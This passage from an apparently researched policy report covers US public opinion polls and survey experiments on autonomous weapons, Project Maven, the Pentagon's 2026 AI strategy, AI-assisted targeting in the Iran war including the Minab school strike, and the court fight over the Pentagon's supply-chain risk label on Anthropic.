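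Morning Consult surveyed another 2,200 adults from March 6 to 8 for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Three-quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force should "involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to" AI. Seventy-three percent wanted a human operator to approve the use of force before an AI-powered system could kill, while 12 percent were opposed and 15 percent were unsure.

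Those two questions describe different rules, since the drone attack in the valley could satisfy the first but would break the second. Because they drew nearly the same support, most respondents probably did not distinguish the Pentagon's standard from the campaigners'. A senator who writes "human judgment" into a bill can claim the support of three-quarters of the public, and so can the faith leaders who wanted a person to authorise every strike.

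When Morning Consult asked whether AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide alone to take a life, 57 percent disagreed and 29 percent agreed. The word "ever" may have made some people think of exceptions such as missile defence. People also had to answer a yes-or-no question by agreeing or disagreeing, which may have confused some of them.

The sponsor's press release, Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is accurate about weapons but overstates support for limits on surveillance. Three-quarters of respondents were concerned about the surveillance AI could make possible, but only 57 percent supported limits on the government's use of it.

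Most people seem to object much less to AI that helps soldiers than to AI that replaces their decisions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from finding supply routes in satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The autonomous system was the least accepted use in every country. People who saw AI as good for society were the most likely to support its military uses, followed by people with hawkish views. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mainly affected views of the fully autonomous weapon.

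So the public probably agrees with campaigners more on autonomous weapons than on the halt to AI targeting that Amnesty's joint statement demanded. The fieldwork predates the war with Iran, which could have changed opinions. But in Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), which collected open-ended answers in May, a plurality supported AI in military targeting, after respondents had answered abstract questions more sceptically.

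Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported in October that eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control, but the poll covered AI in general, so it is weak evidence of public opinion on AI weapons.

### China and a treaty

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults about autonomous weapons between April 25 and May 5, 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reported that 48 percent opposed developing them and 39 percent supported it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed the weapons first, 53 percent supported developing them and 32 percent opposed it.

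The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation seems to have found the opposite a few months later. It surveyed 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025, after showing them arguments that experts on each side had reviewed. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 percent in 2024. Most respondents also found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the warning that enemies might gain an advantage.

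The two results are compatible because people can want nobody to have these weapons and still want their own country to have them if China does. A treaty would bind rivals too, while Gallup's second question supposed that rivals had already gone ahead with the weapons. The 75 percent support for a treaty among ordinary Republicans also suggests that they worry less about international bodies than libertarians such as Ron Paul do.

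Anyone who wants Congress to act alone faces a problem because a rule in the defense bill would bind only American forces. The March poll found 73 percent support for human approval, but its question did not mention China. Republicans were already divided in the ITIF poll, where 48 percent said the country must develop AI-controlled weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries and 34 percent wanted a ban. Among all adults, the most popular position, held by 49 percent, was to research the weapons without deploying them.

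### Anthropic, surveillance and party loyalty

In the ITIF poll, 56 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute, and 12 percent had heard a lot. Sixty-seven percent thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagreed. That share fell to 53 percent when the question offered full military access as the alternative.

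*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a Change Research survey of 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12, found a much wider split between the parties. The pollsters described Anthropic's rules and Hegseth's view that AI companies have a duty to support national defense without conditions. Overall, 47 percent sided with Anthropic and 31 percent with Hegseth, but Republicans preferred Hegseth by 62 to 14 percent. In the ITIF poll two weeks earlier, Republicans who knew of the dispute were almost evenly divided, with 44 percent calling the penalties on Anthropic necessary and 39 percent calling them overreach.

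Naming Hegseth probably gave Republicans a partisan cue. That may not explain the whole difference, because ITIF's party figures cover only people who already knew of the dispute, and by the second poll the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a risk and the company had sued.

Surveillance divides the parties less. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes warrantless surveillance, commissioned a poll of 1,251 likely voters from March 6 to 8. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 53 percent said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations. Sixty-six percent, including 52 percent of Republicans, said the same about access for analysing citizens' personal data. In the ITIF poll, 71 percent of Republicans agreed that monitoring Americans with AI without a warrant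 violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Libertarians and left-wing civil liberties groups therefore have more potential supporters when they campaign against surveillance than when they defend Anthropic.

Small differences between these polls mean little, because support can depend on which supplier recruited the respondents. In spring 2026 EMI Research Solutions (2026), a market research firm, asked about AI companies working with the government on defence and found 31 percent in favour and 32 percent against. Support ranged from 22 to 42 percent across suppliers.

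The table gives the percentage who took each position.

| Poll | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 2026 | A human should always make the final decision on lethal force | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | Work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 74 | 77 | 75 |
| ITIF, February 2026 | AI-powered mass surveillance is too dangerous | 54 | 63 | 45 |
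| ITIF, February 2026 | AI companies may restrict how their technology is used | 53 | 58 | 43 |
| ITIF, February 2026 | Penalising Anthropic is overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 50 | 57 | 39 |
| Change Research, March 2026 | Side with Anthropic, not Hegseth | 47 | 78 | 14 |
| EMI Research Solutions, spring 2026 | Support AI firms working on defence | 31 | 25 | 47 |
| ITIF, February 2026 | Develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 21 | 16 | 35 |

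### What moves opinion in experiments

A survey experiment randomly gives people different versions of a question or story, so any difference in their answers should come from the wording. Charli Carpenter ran an early one in 2013 to check Human Rights Watch's claim that the public found fully autonomous weapons repugnant. Most Americans in the survey opposed them, as did 73 percent of active-duty personnel, though a national survey includes few active-duty personnel. Critics had accused campaigners of using the phrase "killer robots" to frighten people, so Carpenter gave some respondents that phrase and others "fully autonomous weapons", and found no clear difference in their answers.

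Carpenter and Kevin Young later tested the suspicion that Hollywood had caused opposition to the weapons. They asked 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and shows they had seen, half of them before the questions on weapons and half after. They reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that neither the label nor being asked about science fiction first changed the general public's views. Heavy viewers were more opposed, especially when asked about science fiction first. The study did not assign people to watch more science fiction, so science fiction may not have caused the heavy viewers' opposition.

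Information about the weapons themselves has a larger effect. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz 2016) reports a 2015 online experiment that varied what Americans heard about how well the weapons worked and what they were for. Support ranged from 41 percent when the weapons were offensive and worked no better than the alternatives to 61 percent when they protected American soldiers and worked better, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research.

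In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only conditions favourable to the weapons. Horowitz denied any bias in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). He argued that answers to a question without context cannot separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons, and that people with unformed opinions give unstable answers. Both had a point, since Horowitz showed that favourable information about the weapons could produce majority support, but his experiment could not show how far unfavourable information would have reduced support.

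*Mind over Metal*, a preregistered experiment published in 2026 by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, compared support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied the information respondents received about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* explains that earlier studies had mostly used terrorists as the enemy, which might have inflated support. The type of enemy had no significant effect, and people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

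Members of the same team had earlier tested three of the campaigners' arguments, that autonomous weapons make mistakes, leave nobody responsible and violate human dignity. They gave each of 999 Americans one of five versions of a story about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought the weapons made more errors than systems with human operators. The evidence that dignity mattered was limited.

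That is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos poll, in which most opponents objected on moral grounds. The most likely explanation is that people can state a principle without weighing it against anything, while a story about a particular mission makes them weigh it against lives. Some people do reject the weapons regardless of the results. According to Jungherr and colleagues, work by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey found both moral opposition and opposition that depends on how well the weapons perform. A study in Japan by Arai and Matsumoto, described in the 2025 review, found no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

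The experiments suggest that Human Rights Watch would lose some public support if machines stopped making mistakes, even though its dignity argument would still apply. Campaigners would then find it harder to publicly answer Wittes's reply to *Losing Humanity*, that machines might sometimes protect civilians better than humans do.

A lasting stigma could change public attitudes toward autonomous weapons. Lauren Sukin showed Americans hypothetical strikes that varied at random in weapon type, expected civilian deaths and effectiveness. Civilian deaths affected their judgments most, but they still ranked weapons by type when the other features were equal. They found cyberattacks the most acceptable, and cluster munitions more acceptable than chemical and biological weapons. Campaigners would like autonomous weapons to rank at the bottom.

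### Unexpected messengers

An unusual coalition is supposed to persuade people because some of its members seem to speak against their own side. Two studies of foreign policy, neither about AI, give this idea some support. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks described several survey experiments in which Americans trusted a conciliatory policy towards a rival more when a hawkish president pursued it. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) found that opposition from senior officers lowered support for using force abroad by more than their endorsement raised it.

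A survey question about military AI comes closer, but its messengers, military experts, were predictable ones. The Reagan Foundation's pollsters interviewed 2,507 adults between October 23 and November 3, 2025. In *National Defense Survey*, Anderson, Shaw and Classen (2025) reported that 27 percent thought it a good idea to integrate AI further into military systems, 24 percent thought it a bad idea, and 47 percent said it was too soon to tell. Support rose to 38 percent after respondents heard that military experts thought AI could give the United States an advantage over China. The increase does not show whether the experts or the mention of China persuaded them. Opinion did not change when respondents then heard that existing policy keeps human decision-makers in authority, especially over lethal force. They may have doubted the assurance or already assumed it.

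Generals may also be less persuasive than they were in 1996. The Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted just after the November midterm elections, found the lowest share of Americans with a great deal of trust in the military since the series began in 2018.

Researchers could test Vance's influence directly by showing some Republicans his statement that humans must make decisions over life and death, and showing others the same words without his name. Because 81 percent of Republicans already accept that principle, the experiment would need to ask a harder question, such as whether American forces should need human approval for each strike even if China's did not.

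### Opinion and votes in Congress

Polls can measure how many people might support a demand, and experiments can show which arguments would gain or lose their support, but neither shows whether legislators respond. Jungherr and colleagues note this limit of their own survey, which did not observe how policymakers or armed forces use public opinion.

People who tell pollsters that humans should control weapons may never vote on the issue, and most respondents in February had barely heard of the dispute that put it in the news. In the March poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 31 percent did not know what the government should do when a company refuses such uses, while 41 percent wanted it to negotiate. Republican lawmakers could therefore accept limits on autonomous weapons without offending most of their voters, but they could probably also reject them without losing much support.

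## What the Pentagon and its suppliers did

A coalition reaches the fourth level of influence when it changes how armed forces act. The best-documented success on military AI came in 2018, when Google's employees persuaded the company to leave a Pentagon programme.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to build software that could pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage, and Google was one of its suppliers. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a signed letter that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when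 it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but said Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

The evidence that the staff caused this is unusually good. Their demand came first, the principles met much of it, and Greene told employees at an internal meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Leaked emails showed that executives expected the work to grow, so Google also had a commercial reason to stay.

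Google gradually returned to military work. In 2022 it joined Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in a military cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, which its principles allowed. In February 2025 it deleted its promise about weapons and surveillance. That July the Pentagon hired Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to develop AI agents, and by the end of the year Google's Gemini was running on a new platform for Pentagon staff. In April 2026 Google signed a classified contract that more than 580 of its employees opposed.

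The protest had even less effect on Maven itself, because Palantir took over much of the work. Toh and Ayoub report that Maven became a permanent programme with its own funding and now also draws on phone locations, social media and radar. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times its original budget. American forces used Maven to find targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen before the war with Iran.

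Google's staff had less leverage in 2026. Far fewer of them signed, rival companies were ready to take the work, and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing. Which of these mattered most is unclear. But Google left the drone-swarm contest that February after an ethics review, so objections inside the company may still affect particular projects.

### The January strategy and "any lawful use"

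On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon issued three memos on AI and innovation, which Hegseth promoted in a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the main memo, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The department wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as Toh and Ayoub quote it.

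Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid anything the law permits. No American law bans autonomous weapons, so the clause allows a use that Anthropic had refused. By the end of April at least three makers of large AI models had accepted such terms. OpenAI did so in February, as xAI reportedly did, and Google followed. The published part of OpenAI's contract bars the department from using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This excludes little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack.

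The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Directive 3000.09 is non-statutory, and the wording seems broad enough to let the board waive the directive's reviews, though this is unclear. The armed services have taken the same approach, and the U.S. Navy has adopted its own strategy for an "AI-first" fleet.

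### Cuts to testing and civilian protection

Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth also halved the office that oversees operational testing of 268 major weapons systems and ended its contractor support. The directive still requires realistic tests, but fewer people can now verify them. Such tests can find problems. In a Navy exercise off California, one company's drone boats, which ran Anduril's software, proved so hard to coordinate that the Navy paused operations for safety. Anduril said it later fixed the fault.

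Congress had directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022. Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts stopped the centre from updating the "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

### AI targeting in Iran

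The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, seven weeks after the January memos. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* draws on remarks by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to describe how American forces used Maven. The software combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It identified which American unit was best placed to hit a target, then proposed a route and a weapon.

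Accounts differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude in choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, described a smaller role for Claude, which scanned and summarised documents while Maven suggested and ranked targets. In both accounts, Maven was a decision-support system and people formally approved the strikes.

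The speed of the strikes is better documented than the quality of the decisions. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that The Decoder cites. The report also warned that the Pentagon had underfunded the means of reviewing lethal decisions.

### What investigators have established about Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. At least one American missile struck it, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under. It puts the toll between 157 and 168, with the higher figure coming from Iranian state media.

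The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Air Force Times reported that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall between the two by 2016. The school also had its own website. An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had recognised the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but that the people who develop targets never learned of this. The Decoder, summarising the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that the analyst had recorded the change in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

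These explanations come from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. An official told Michigan Public (2026) in March that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. In late June Trump said, "I don't think it was us." The Pentagon accepted responsibility within a month of a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. This time it planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). A week after the vote, the Friends Committee on National Legislation still described the investigation as ongoing.

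In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the report is not binding. The mission also concluded that the missile hit the building it was aimed at, which is consistent with the account of an outdated database. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

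AI's role in the strike remains an allegation. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had picked the school, and Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to discuss AI with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) while its investigation continued. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They said the compound was probably on a list that American staff had compiled over decades, while AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets.

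Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since an internet search revealed the school. But the software would have found it only if someone had told it to search, and a model that relied on the official database would have repeated the error. AI could also have contributed to the mistake without choosing the school, because planners who prepare a thousand strikes in a day have less time to question each one. There is no public evidence that this happened at Minab. It is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

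A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing followed naturally from the cuts to civilian protection. The timing is consistent with that, but the analyst's note had been in the wrong system since 2019, under three administrations. Better-staffed offices might have found it, though nobody has shown that they would have.

### The coalition for speed

The coalition that wants faster adoption includes startups, investors, officials and some military analysts. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has argued that the department underused AI for years. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said when the January strategy came out. Supporters want to deter China and spare soldiers' lives, and point to Ukraine, where cheap drones have destroyed far more expensive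 equipment and both sides constantly change their software.

The Minab disaster also gives advocates of faster procurement an argument. The Pentagon's replacement for its 1980s target database is years behind schedule, and that delay may have helped cause the disaster. Some targeting experts want software that compares every target with public maps and flags conflicts for a person to check. Human rights groups could support that tool, but it is a reason to check targets faster, and the Pentagon first sped up how it chose them. Fast procurement has also produced disappointing weapons. Toh and Ayoub report that drones from American startups struggled in Ukraine with range, payload and jamming.

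Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about double its 2020 total, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about triple. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million and RTX $10.6 million. Lockheed's defense contracts were worth $76 billion that year and Palantir's $903 million, so Palantir spent roughly thirty times as much as Lockheed on lobbying per dollar of contracts, though some of Palantir's lobbying probably concerned its other business.

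Campaign money may be larger. In August 2025 AI investors and companies founded Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes candidates who want to slow AI down. Its backers include Andreessen, Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It focuses mainly on AI regulation in general, so the total is a poor measure of spending on weapons policy.

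People with ties to the industry have also served in government. Michael Obadal, formerly of Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025 and promised to stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances. The Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives, including Palantir's Shyam Sankar, as lieutenant colonels to advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired a commission on AI that Congress set up in 2018, and in 2021 Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law.

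Yandle's theory fits this coalition better than it fits any of the campaigners' alliances, because the coalition combines a moral case about deterrence and soldiers' lives with firms that profit from the result. But the lobbying totals do not prove that companies caused the January strategy. Trump and Hegseth wanted a faster military anyway, and the war in Ukraine would have pushed any administration towards drones.

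### The new command and the fourth level

Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command would be the twelfth combatant command, and the Pentagon needs Congress's approval to create it, according to Weeks (2026) in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*. Each service will set up its own component, as Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth named the project to build the command after the 1415 Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows beat heavily armoured French knights.

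At the same time, Hegseth started Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which relayed reporting by The Intercept, its leaders are Elon Musk, who signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons; Newt Gingrich, the former House speaker; and Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder.

On the public record, no camp has made American forces give up a weapon, slow their targeting or add a check on it, though commanders may have declined to use some systems without announcing it. Even Directive 3000.09, which is binding, has had little visible effect on conduct. In 2019, seven years after it took effect, the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever had to go through the directive's senior review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that had changed. The Friends Committee on National Legislation,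 which lobbies for limits, acknowledged in November that neither Minab nor the fight with Anthropic had slowed the Pentagon.

The November 30 memo on the new command set deadlines of January 7 for nominating its first commander and October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating. The memo says Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

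## Court briefs in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

After Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, more than a dozen groups filed amicus briefs, which offer a court the views of people who are not parties to the case. Nearly all supported the company, including groups that rarely take the same side. Most wanted judges to stop the government from punishing a supplier, and few asked for any limit on weapons.

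### Two refusals and a deadline

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Officials did not treat those terms as a danger at first, and they gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed these facts as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

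That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

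Anthropic's refusal on weapons was narrower than what campaigners want. Amodei objected to what "today's technology" could do, so a more reliable model might have removed his objection. He also said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The limit was also only a contract clause. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limit.

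On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label and barred any company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

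### What each side argued

The government started from the principle that elected leaders, not suppliers, decide how the armed forces fight within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. In a memo dated March 2, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called an AI model a "black box" and wrote that a hostile supplier could hide biases in it or disable it during an operation. A commander who discovers in battle that a model will not do a lawful task also loses time, whatever the supplier's motives.

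Officials cited several incidents as evidence. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while speaking to a software vendor. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Michael also said the company had attacked the department in the press while private talks continued.

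The government argued in court that judges should defer to its predictions about supply-chain risk because such predictions fall within its expertise, and that ordinary contracting rules would not have kept Claude out of subcontractors' work. It denied that Anthropic's speech influenced the decision, arguing that officials would have seen the same risk if the company had refused without saying so publicly, and that they had kept negotiating after its public statements.

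Anthropic replied that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and the company had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told officials that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The government's conduct also suggested that it did not fear sabotage. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential, and on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that a deal was "very close".

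By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box system. It also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all business with the company. Its remaining arguments were that Anthropic might hide something in a future model and that officials no longer trusted the company. Lin pointed out that hidden changes can't be ruled out with certainty for any AI supplier.

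### Two laws and opposite rulings

The Pentagon applied the label under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its opening appeal brief. Challenges under the newer statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so the company filed two cases on March 9.

| | Northern District of California (Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Katsas and Rao; Henderson dissenting) |
|---|---|---|
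| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, enacted after a 2010 Senate report | Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 act |
| Whose sabotage counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the label and both bans | April 8: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the government |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | A contract refusal, not speech, led to the exclusion |
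| Due process | Anthropic got no notice or chance to reply beforehand | The department gave prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
| Did the law allow the label? | No | Yes |

The wording of the laws explains part of the split. Lin held that Section 3252 is meant for covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Section 4713 does not mention adversaries and covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found ample support for the risk of such manipulation. He wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that the model had refused government users more than once.

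Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). At the May argument she had called it a "spectacular overreach". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

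The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline about why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. Katsas pointed to the contract dispute, noting that the Pentagon had hired Anthropic despite its years of campaigning for AI safety and acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin pointed to the publicity, noting that the contract restrictions had existed for two years without trouble and that nobody raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

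The timing doesn't show whether officials acted on Anthropic's refusal or its criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both the final refusal and the public criticism. Michael's memo is better evidence, but it supports both judges' readings. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The courts also applied different legal tests. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive and, once she found that it was, required the government to prove it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. If officials had mixed motives, Anthropic could win under Lin's test and lose under the D.C. Circuit's.

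Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, and the petition was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed panel rulings that sided with the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin ruled against the wider bans, which covered use by other agencies and contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's appeal of her March order is on hold at both sides' request, and Axios expected an appeal of the August ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

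### Who filed, and why

Fifteen amicus briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic. The only one supporting the government came from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. Many of the groups that filed these briefs also filed in California. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the California briefs.

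The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cato, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association filed a free-speech brief. They argued that the demand to remove Claude's limits was compelled speech because Claude's design is protected speech. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a separate brief.

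Several conservative or free-market groups worried about state power over business. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued that the government had used its buying power to control conduct outside the contract, and that this would destabilise markets. It also said the label lacked an "intelligible principle", the guidance that Congress must give when it hands power to officials. The Freedom Economy Business Association, a conservative group, filed jointly with progressive investors and the American Federation of Teachers, whose president, Randi Weingarten, had signed the Pro-Human declaration. This may be the least likely partnership in the case, but businesses and investors who act on their convictions, whatever those are, have an interest in being able to refuse a customer.

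Technology companies had a commercial interest. Four trade associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), described cancelled contracts and members who did not know whether they could keep selling products built with Claude. A smaller group, ACT | The App Association, said small software firms could not work out what the ban covered. Microsoft, which works with both Anthropic and the Pentagon, asked for a pause and said a negotiated settlement would be best, citing the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI as a sign that one was possible. A settlement suited a contractor that wanted the dispute to end, but it would have left Anthropic's two refusals open to bargaining.

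Nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic's red lines and said today's AI cannot handle fully autonomous killing. But they also said the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract and bought from another company. Some of them worked for one such company, which had just agreed to supply the Pentagon.

The American Federation of Government Employees, which represents federal workers, described the label as part of a wider campaign against the administration's opponents, including unions and law firms. The union had itself lost a retaliation case against the administration in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's. Lin distinguished that ruling because the hostile remarks in the union's case appeared only in talking points that accompanied the order, while in Anthropic's case they were in the orders themselves.

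None of the briefs in the D.C. Circuit came from a restraint think tank, the Arms Control Association or Human Rights Watch. Libertarians were the best represented of the four camps that argue about military AI, mainly because the case had come to be about government power.

### The officers and the theologians

Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed one brief supporting Anthropic, and a group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists filed another. The two groups gave reasons that had little in common.

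The officers said the label was an unprecedented step that seemed disconnected from the purposes of the law, and called it "retribution against a private company". They feared that it would scare technology firms away from the Pentagon and keep the latest tools from the troops.

The theologians wrote that it is reasonable to set limits on a technology that can violate life, dignity and freedom. They applauded Anthropic's "principled ethical stance" and noted that the Vatican had spoken against autonomous weapons since at least 2013. They supported the company because it had refused two uses of AI that they opposed.

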